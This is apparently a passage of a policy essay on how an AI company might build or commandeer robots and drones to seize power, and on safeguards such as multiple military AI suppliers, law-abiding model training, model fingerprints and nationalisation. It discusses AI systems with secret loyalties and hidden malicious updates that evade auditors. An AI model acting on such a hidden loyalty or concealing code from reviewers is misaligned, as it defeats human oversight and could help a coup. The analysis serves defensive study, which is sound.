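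Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as something to prevent, not as a forecast. Its timetable already looks too fast, since it has humanoid robots doing almost any human job by 2027. The start of the quarrel is easier to believe than the end, because a company whose data centres could be attacked has a legitimate reason to want its own air defences. Amazon's data centres in the Gulf had none of their own when Iranian drones hit them in March 2026.

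### Faster research, slower factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, so research would speed up enormously once the two totals were similar. They expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive.

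Weapons fall in between. AI could write and test much of a drone's software in simulation, but somebody has to test whether its motor survives mud and heat. Factories take even longer because builders have to pour concrete and wait for machine tools, though robots working day and night would shorten this.

Companies have taken anything from a month to three years to switch production in an emergency. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941, finished its first complete bomber in autumn 1942 and reached one an hour only in 1944, with the government paying. In 2020 General Motors delivered ventilators about a month after its first talks with Ventec, a ventilator maker. General Motors was copying a design that already worked, and a ventilator is much simpler than a bomber. A company making small drones, with robots that could change jobs after a software update,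 would probably take closer to a month than three years.

The argument needs four things to happen: AI has to speed up research enormously, robots have to become good workers, one company has to gain a huge industrial lead, and that company has to arm itself before the state stops it. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 6 per cent. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how someone could find every step fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

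### Robots in December 2026

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Three Chinese companies shipped the most: AgiBot with nearly 5,200, Unitree with 4,200 and UBTech with 1,000. The American makers Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 each. The total for 2026 will almost certainly be much higher. None of the three Chinese companies is a frontier AI company, though Google supplies AI models to robot makers such as Boston Dynamics.

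Humanoid robots' abilities are still limited. Unitree's can run, dance and box, and many of its customers are universities and entertainers. Agility's robots carry boxes in warehouses, and Figure's robots spent about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing metal sheets for welding. UBTech told the Financial Times early in 2026 that its factory model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks. Most humanoids can operate for a few hours before they need charging or a battery swap. A robot guard would also have to cope with stairs, locked doors and people trying to push it over.

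Tesla, which Elon Musk runs, has the most ambitious plans. It is starting up a line in Fremont, California, that should eventually make a million Optimus robots a year, and it has begun work on a larger plant in Texas. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said Tesla should have a "very useful" robot in large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla should first deliver robots to outside customers at about the same time, for dangerous or repetitive industrial work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

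Tesla's target of a million Optimus robots a year from its Fremont line is a long-run one, and the company reports no revenue from Optimus yet (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). Musk did not say how many robots Tesla would build in 2027. Tesla's own report still shows a dash instead of a figure for Optimus production capacity (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

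Musk has missed earlier dates. Fortune reported that in January 2025 Tesla had an internal plan to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, though Musk expected only several thousand. He then hoped for high production in 2026. Tesla has also been late with its cars, but it eventually delivered them. It reached 5,000 Model 3s a week in the summer of 2018, about six months after its target date, according to Fortune.

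According to the Chinese news service Cailianshe (2026), Musk told the December meeting that a demonstration robot is fairly easy to make. He said the hard part is making one that works reliably for a long time without engineers watching it. Such a robot also needs nimble, durable hands, and he noted that human hands repair themselves.

Some of Tesla's competitors think a humanoid is the wrong shape for its robots. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a factory-robot company, told CNN in *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) that the human form evolved for reasons unconnected with manufacturing. A company that wanted weapons would have even less reason to make them humanoid. Humanoids matter to the build-out argument mainly because they could run factories designed for people.

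### Musk's "robot army"

On a call with investors in October 2025, Musk asked whether he would have "at least a strong influence" over "this robot army" if Tesla built it. Tesla's shareholders were about to vote on a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion in shares, which could raise his stake from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent, Fortune reported. Two firms that advise shareholders had recommended rejecting the plan, and Musk called them "corporate terrorists". He said he wanted the shares for their votes, not for money to spend.

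Elon Musk said he needed a stake of at least 20 per cent in Tesla, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) quotes him as wanting strong influence, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". EVwire reported that shareholders approved his pay plan that November with about 75 per cent support, and that one of its targets is a million Optimus robots in use.

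Musk seems to have meant a very large workforce by "army", and he did not suggest in these remarks that the robots would carry weapons. More revealingly, he treated command of them as a matter for Tesla's shareholders. Unlike a national army, a company's robots are under the control of its managers rather than a government. The board can dismiss those managers, and Musk wanted enough votes to secure his own influence.

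Tesla does not develop frontier general-purpose AI models, but Musk's SpaceX has developed them since it bought xAI. The two companies are discussing a merger. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told the December meeting that the talks were progressing but had not produced an agreement. A merged company would put frontier AI, robots, satellite communications and rockets under one management.

### Armed robots in Ukraine

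Robots already fight in Ukraine, and hardly any of them look human. Most of the ground robots are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that take supplies to the front and bring back the wounded. Others carry machine guns or explosives.

In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones instead of infantry. In July 2025 Russian soldiers surrendered to machines belonging to the 3rd Assault Brigade, and a drone led them to the Ukrainian lines. The unit that operated a robot with a heavy machine gun says it later held a position for about six weeks. Robots have therefore helped to seize and hold ground and take prisoners, which a cyberattack or a refusal of service cannot do.

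People still command these robots and drones. Soldiers steer the ground robots by remote control, and others reload and repair them. Human pilots fly most of the drones, though software increasingly guides the last part of the flight after the pilot has picked a target. These soldiers serve in ordinary brigades or in the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch Ukraine created in 2024. Hundreds of private companies make the machines and improve them with advice from the troops, but the companies do not give the orders.

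In late 2025 Ukraine's government, which was short of air defences, started a trial that lets companies running critical infrastructure form their own air-defence groups. These groups can shoot, but the air force directs them, so the state is delegating force to them.

A company that wanted to use robots and drones against its own government would also need operators and mechanics, who might refuse. The argument that a company could build its own force depends on machines that can work without these people, but drones still need them after three years of intense drone warfare.

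### How many robots would it take?

A shareholder at Tesla's December meeting pointed out that a million humanoid robots would need many millions of precision gears. The most important are harmonic reducers, which let a small, fast motor turn a joint slowly, accurately and with great strength. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) estimates that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million of these reducers, six times current annual world production. Current production would therefore supply about 167,000 robots a year, if Tesla could buy all of it.

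A common rule for occupying a country is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, holding the United States, with about 340 million people, would take about 6.8 million robots if each did the work of one person. Building them at 167,000 robots a year would take about 41 years.

The gear figures look reasonable. The Optimus that Tesla showed in 2022 had 14 rotary joints in its body, which fits 14 reducers. QbitAI's numbers imply world output of about 2.3 million reducers a year. Factories install about 540,000 industrial robots a year, which would need about 2.2 million harmonic reducers if each robot used four. But manufacturers can work around a shortage. Unitree uses another type of gear in many of its joints, and Musk said that some of Tesla's new gear-making methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones, according to Cailianshe.

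The rule about personnel has weaker support. James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation proposed it in 1995 based on a handful of cases, including the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later compared 171 campaigns and found no threshold above which success became likely. Ordinary policing in the United States takes only about 2.4 officers per 1,000 people, because most people accept it. They might not accept rule by a company, and American civilians own more guns than the country has people.

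The answer changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Robots needed | Robots made per year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the country at present gear output | 6.8 million | 167,000 | 41 years |
| The same, but each robot replaces three people by working longer hours | 2.3 million | 167,000 | 14 years |
| Hold the country, with output doubling every year | 6.8 million | 167,000 in the first year | just over 5 years |
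| Hold the country with Tesla's Fremont line at its full target | 6.8 million | 1 million | 7 years |
| Hold the country with a plant ten times as large | 6.8 million | 10 million | 8 months |
| Hold Washington, DC (700,000 people) | 14,000 | 167,000 | 1 month |
| Seize key buildings with the equivalent of three battalions | 2,000 | 167,000 | 4 to 5 days |

These times assume that no robot wears out. If robots last five years, a fleet cannot exceed five years' production. At 167,000 robots a year, it would stop growing at about 830,000, and even the Fremont line at full capacity could sustain only 5 million. No company could therefore occupy the United States with humanoids until production grows far beyond today's plans or each robot can do the work of several people.

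Cost would be less of an obstacle. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and might cost less than $1 once they are mass-produced. Running 6.8 million robots day and night would cost about $1.1 trillion a year at $18 an hour and $60 billion at $1. The lower figure is less than a third of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026.

Seizing the capital is the more worrying case, since 2,000 robots could be supplied in a few days. But forces that small have won coups mostly because the rest of the army stood aside, and soldiers would be less likely to stand aside for a company's robots. Soldiers who saw the robots outside the White House would know that no fellow officer was in charge, and few would expect to share in the victory. The robots might have to defeat units that a general could have persuaded to stay in barracks, unless the company had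 also deceived those units or looked impossible to beat.

Small drones avoid the gear shortage. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million attack drones in 2025, or about 12,000 a day, for roughly $600 each. A company with that many could kill a great many people, punish those who refused its orders and make the police afraid to approach its leaders. But most small drones fly for well under an hour, and they can't search a building or guard a prisoner, so a company with only drones could terrorise a country but not run it. This matters less in Forethought's example, because the company's other robots already do much of the country's work.

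### What officials could see in time

Large factories are hard to hide because they need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and because investors follow their suppliers closely. National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reported that news about Optimus production lifted the shares of Chinese robotics companies in October 2026.

A factory for household robots is not evidence of a plot, but weapons leave clearer signs. American companies need a federal licence to make or buy explosives, federal law restricts armed civilian drones, and a company would have to test new weapons outdoors. It would also have to keep testing them after fighting began. Ukrainian makers keep changing their drones because Russian jamming defeats designs that worked a few months earlier.

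Large projects have sometimes stayed secret. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. Russia's security services had failed to notice about eighteen months of preparation. The attack destroyed or damaged valuable bombers but did not threaten Putin's hold on power. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most Americans knew nothing about it until the bombing of Hiroshima. But the American government was protecting that secret, and a company building its own force would have to hide it from the government.

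If robots also ran the company's mines and power stations, officials would have fewer suppliers and workers to question. They could still look at satellite images, but a delivery drone factory may look much like a weapons factory from above.

To succeed, the company has to finish arming before the government notices, decides what to do and acts. Suppose arming takes 90 days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas the Justice Department's case against Google over internet search took nearly four years to reach a ruling that Google had broken the law. A government that moved as fast as the Commerce Department could stop the company with weeks to spare if it noticed early enough. In Forethought's example, the government tries to break up a monopoly, which can take as long as the Google case and gives the chief executive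 advance warning.

Officials also need grounds to act. If they raided a popular company too early, they might find only household robots and have to defend the raid in court, but if they waited for proof, they might act too late. The decision would be even harder because shutting the company down could deprive the country of a large part of its industry.

Factories, like data centres, can't move, so the government could seize them, cut their power or bomb them. Steckler points out that most American weapons work without AI or the internet, so the company could not count on disabling them beforehand. Its own weapons would have to win their first battle against an enemy that had spent decades preparing for war.

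### Robots already sold

A company that could command the robots its customers had already bought might not need a secret stockpile. Makers and dealers of connected machines often keep some control over them. In 2022 Russian troops stole farm vehicles from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, but the dealer locked them remotely. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could in theory stop some of its buses remotely. Tesla's staff can even move the company's driverless taxis, called Cybercabs, remotely when they get stuck, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports.

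Switching off a million robots would be a refusal of service, but making them attack people would be much harder. The company would have to write software that made the robots disobey their owners, test it secretly and send it to all of them at nearly the same time. Its engineers might refuse to do this, but the company wouldn't need them if AI systems could do the work. Outside researchers can examine software updates, but they might miss something that a much more capable AI had hidden.

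There would also be few robots in Washington at first. If Americans owned a million humanoids, spread evenly across the population, the city would have about 2,000. That equals the three battalions in the table, but the robots would be unarmed, scattered among homes and warehouses, and able to run for only a few hours on a charge. They could injure people and briefly cause panic, which might help a plotter who had other forces, but they could hardly hold the city. With 100 million robots in the country, Washington would have about 200,000, and they would heavily outnumber its police.

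Robots that a company sold to the police or the army would be more dangerous, because they would be armed and people would expect to see them at government buildings. The buyers could insist on approving every software update before installing it. But they would still depend on the maker to write the updates, and they would need enough expertise to understand what they were approving.

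## What would keep AI companies from acquiring force, and at what cost?

Researchers have proposed safeguards against most of the ways in which a company might gain force, but few of these are law anywhere.

| Safeguard | Who would enforce it | What exists in December 2026 | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers of military AI | The defence ministry, and the legislature through its budget | The Pentagon buys from three frontier AI companies by choice, but Maven comes from Palantir alone | Give one company all the work, or let the suppliers merge |
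| No one person commands enough AI systems for a coup | The legislature, the courts and other officers | Human chains of command, with no equivalent rule for autonomous weapons | Claim emergency powers |
| AI that obeys the law | Developers, checked by outside auditors | Rules that companies write for their own models | Retrain the model |
| Companies must sell any model they use internally | A regulator with outside inspectors | Nothing | Hide the model, delay the sale or charge an absurd price |
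| No weapons on general-purpose robots | Robot makers or, under a law, police and courts | A 2022 pledge by six companies | Leave the pledge, or ask for an exemption |

### Military AI

Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems cannot spread to every weapon. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of hiding such a loyalty in its systems. With four suppliers instead of one, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises from 5 to 19 per cent, but the chance that all are disloyal falls from 5 per cent to one in 160,000. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. Using four suppliers also costs the army money, because it has to make their products work together.

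The researchers also want any order to autonomous weapons to pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto it. The rules for American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. No single officer can launch a missile, but the president alone can order a launch. A similar rule for drones would hinder a company that had recruited one general, but not a company allied with the president.

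Shared command is slow, and drones defending a city have to act before a judge could decide. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei partly avoids this problem by proposing different rules for domestic and foreign use. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for police, and suggests that courts or a legal panel might hold an "off switch" for such weapons generally. The ban would do little to limit the military in a foreign war. The switch is riskier, because anyone who hacked it could disable the country's autonomous weapons.

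Current American rules mostly aim to keep a human involved. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, June 2026). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. Keeping a human in charge does not by itself divide command, because one person could be in charge of every drone.

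If weapons refused illegal orders, it would matter less who gave them. Forethought admits that such weapons are hard to design. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be president, and the weapons would have to obey one or do nothing. Some preparations for a coup, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers the company's general models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

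A chief executive could try to train such a rule out of a model. To prevent this, Forethought suggests splitting development between teams, having several people review the code, and taking a fingerprint of each finished model. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the billions of numbers that make up the model, and changing even one of them produces a different string. If several outsiders kept copies of the fingerprint, they could tell whether anyone had altered the model later, but not whether someone had corrupted it during training. To check that, auditors would need the training data and the code, which companies guard closely.

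Contracts between companies and governments can also set limits, which Forethought argues a government can't change on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this idea. Hegseth wanted only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to Reason (2026), and when Anthropic kept its limits, the Pentagon went to other companies. Having several suppliers kept the government from depending on Anthropic but also let it avoid Anthropic's restrictions. The two safeguards therefore conflict unless every supplier has the same limits, which would probably require a law.

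### A company's private lead

None of this helps if a company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to design weapons. In her essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes two legal duties, with an outside body checking that companies meet both. A company would have to offer any model it uses internally for sale to outsiders. It would also have to train its models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise.

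She also considers keeping several companies level with each other, but thinks this would be hard to arrange. It would also leave each company less time to make its systems safe. Her first rule has obvious loopholes. A company could run a million copies of a model for itself and sell outsiders a few hours a day at a ruinous price, so the law would have to cover quantity and price as well. It would also have to cover timing, because if capability doubled every half month, a company that could wait two months before selling would have 16 times the capability of its customers.

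The rule has a larger drawback when a model is too dangerous to sell, because the company would then have to stop using it internally, even for research into making it safe. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's American staff could keep using them. Under Cotra's rule they might have had to stop, and the department would have gained a veto over Anthropic's research as well as its products.

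Forethought proposes that companies share dangerous abilities more selectively. Companies would give hacking tools first to the people who secure important systems, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research. Models that are good at political strategy would go to the public where possible, or at least to all the main parties. This avoids selling models that can design weapons to anyone who can pay, but whoever chooses the trusted recipients could leave out opponents.

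Existing law addresses only part of the problem. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to summarise for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But the law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a bloodless seizure of power would probably not count. Anthropic's proposed federal law, which Amodei summarises in his June essay, would let the government block a model's release over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes these dangers worse, but not over a power grab by the developer.

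### Promises by the companies

The omission is a little surprising, because Amodei has himself named AI companies as a danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he lists who might use AI to seize power and, after several kinds of government, calls AI companies "the next tier of risk", in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He points out that they have data centres, the best models, the most expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash". He thinks they mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what an autocrat would need to build would be illegal or very suspicious for a company.

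Amodei's main remedy is to watch the companies closely. He also suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware privately, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, as one way to divide power inside a company. The trust does limit him, but according to Anthropic's original description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent.

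A company's board can be weak, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees had more power than the directors. They used it to restore a chief executive, but they could also use it to stop one, unless AI had replaced them.

Robot makers have already made a promise of the kind Amodei suggests. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review, when possible, what customers planned to do with the robots. They said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

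The pledge's wording covers a company that arms its own robots, but only the companies that signed it enforce it. In Omdia's count of 2025 humanoid shipments, the two makers that signed in 2022, Unitree and Agility, shipped about a third of the world total. AgiBot, UBTech, Tesla and Figure were not among the six original signatories. Makers also can't easily control a robot after selling it. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a military exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's, though Unitree said it did not sell to the army.

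A law would be harder to abandon. In 2023 Boston Dynamics supported a Massachusetts bill that would have banned making, selling or using armed robots, with exceptions for military contractors and for police disposing of explosives. Legislators did not pass it that session. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police kill with robots in emergencies, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

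In June, Guariglia (2026) warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the United States still had no substantial regulation of armed police drones and robots. His *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) sets out what a ban should contain. In July the House of Representatives did pass a bill that would stop the armed forces from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). The bill could keep out robots with a secret loyalty to Beijing, but it would not cover an American company's robots, which could also have a secret loyalty.

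### Who controls the controllers?

Most of these safeguards need a government to enforce them, and in the United States the enforcers largely answer to the president. An official who can inspect a company's models, block their release and decide who gets the strongest ones can use those powers to protect the public from the company, but also to punish a company that refuses to help the president break the law. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic, which a judge called unlawful retaliation, shows that this is a practical worry.

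The value of a safeguard also depends on whether companies or governments pose the greater risk. In the November 2026 estimates from Forethought's newsletter, company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points of risk, and most of the rest involves a head of government. On those figures, a law that halved the risk from companies would increase the total risk if it raised the other risks by more than about a quarter. The numbers are guesses, but anyone who accepts their ranking should be wary of a safeguard that a president can run alone.

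In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes how the usual checks might fail. In her scenario, by the time a head of state with personally loyal AI cancels an election, AI has replaced many of the officials who would have objected, and the AI systems have no good way to report what they see. A company might have prevented this by refusing to supply such systems, but it could hardly refuse if the head of state controlled it.

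### The case for nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the public should take the companies over. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He notes that some of the companies' own researchers think it could kill everyone, and that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should get no compensation. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question", which is close to Weber's view that no private group should hold a weapon the state can't take away.

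Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier article in his newsletter, Forever Wars, explains how this might work. If the AI boom collapsed and the companies asked for a bailout, the government could act on the industry's long-standing claim to be vital to national security by imposing contracts at prices close to confiscation and putting the companies into receivership.

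The law does not clearly allow the government to seize an AI company outright. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court made Truman return the steel mills he had seized. Ackerman suggests restoring that power and, if necessary, adding justices to the Court. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and by September Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Taking both at those prices would cost nearly $3 trillion, around 40 per cent of a year's federal spending.

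AI companies would be much cheaper to nationalize after a crash. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose waiting until then. They argue that market incentives corrupted both companies, which were founded to develop AI responsibly, and that public ownership could align their models with democratic values instead of profit.

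Nationalisation would deal directly with the danger from a chief executive. There would be no private owner to keep a model secret or give it a hidden loyalty, and the state would no longer have to bargain with a supplier it couldn't replace. Nationalisation could also let developers slow down, if they rush because of competition between companies.

### The case against

Ackerman openly wants to use "the sprawling growth of presidential authority" against the oligarchs. He is thinking of a socialist president, but that president's successor would inherit the same powers and models. A court enlarged to approve the seizure would also be less likely to stop what the government did next.

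Forethought has a more specific objection to any plan for a single national project. Independent companies with similar models can check each other's systems for secret loyalties. A single project far ahead of everyone else would have to check itself, perhaps with AI that was already disloyal. It would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best models. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president centralises AI development for national security and gets sole use of the strongest systems, which help his party win huge majorities. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

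The researchers accept that a single project might be safer in other ways, because it would reduce racing and make models harder to steal. If a government insists on one, they would prefer a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation, with oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries.

Free-market writers object to much milder forms of control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the demand for public ownership as the latest of many calls to put a new technology under political management. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reports that Trump has spoken of making the companies partners with the public, which put him unusually close to Senator Bernie Sanders. OpenAI has proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about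 $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes such stakes as the president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. A 5 per cent stake would carry few votes, but it would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with a company it is supposed to restrain.

Ackerman is right that private ownership makes too much depend on the character of a few executives. But in a country whose president commands the armed forces, nationalisation would put the strongest AI and the soldiers under the same person. Amodei's view that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control is more persuasive, though it also suits his interests as the head of an AI company.

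Dividing control would mean giving the power to inspect and object to people whom neither the president nor a chief executive can dismiss. Legal protection from dismissal may not be enough. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Auditors who reported to both parties in Congress, and to a court as well as a ministry, would be harder to silence. They would also be slower, and giving more people access to a model would increase the risk that someone steals it.
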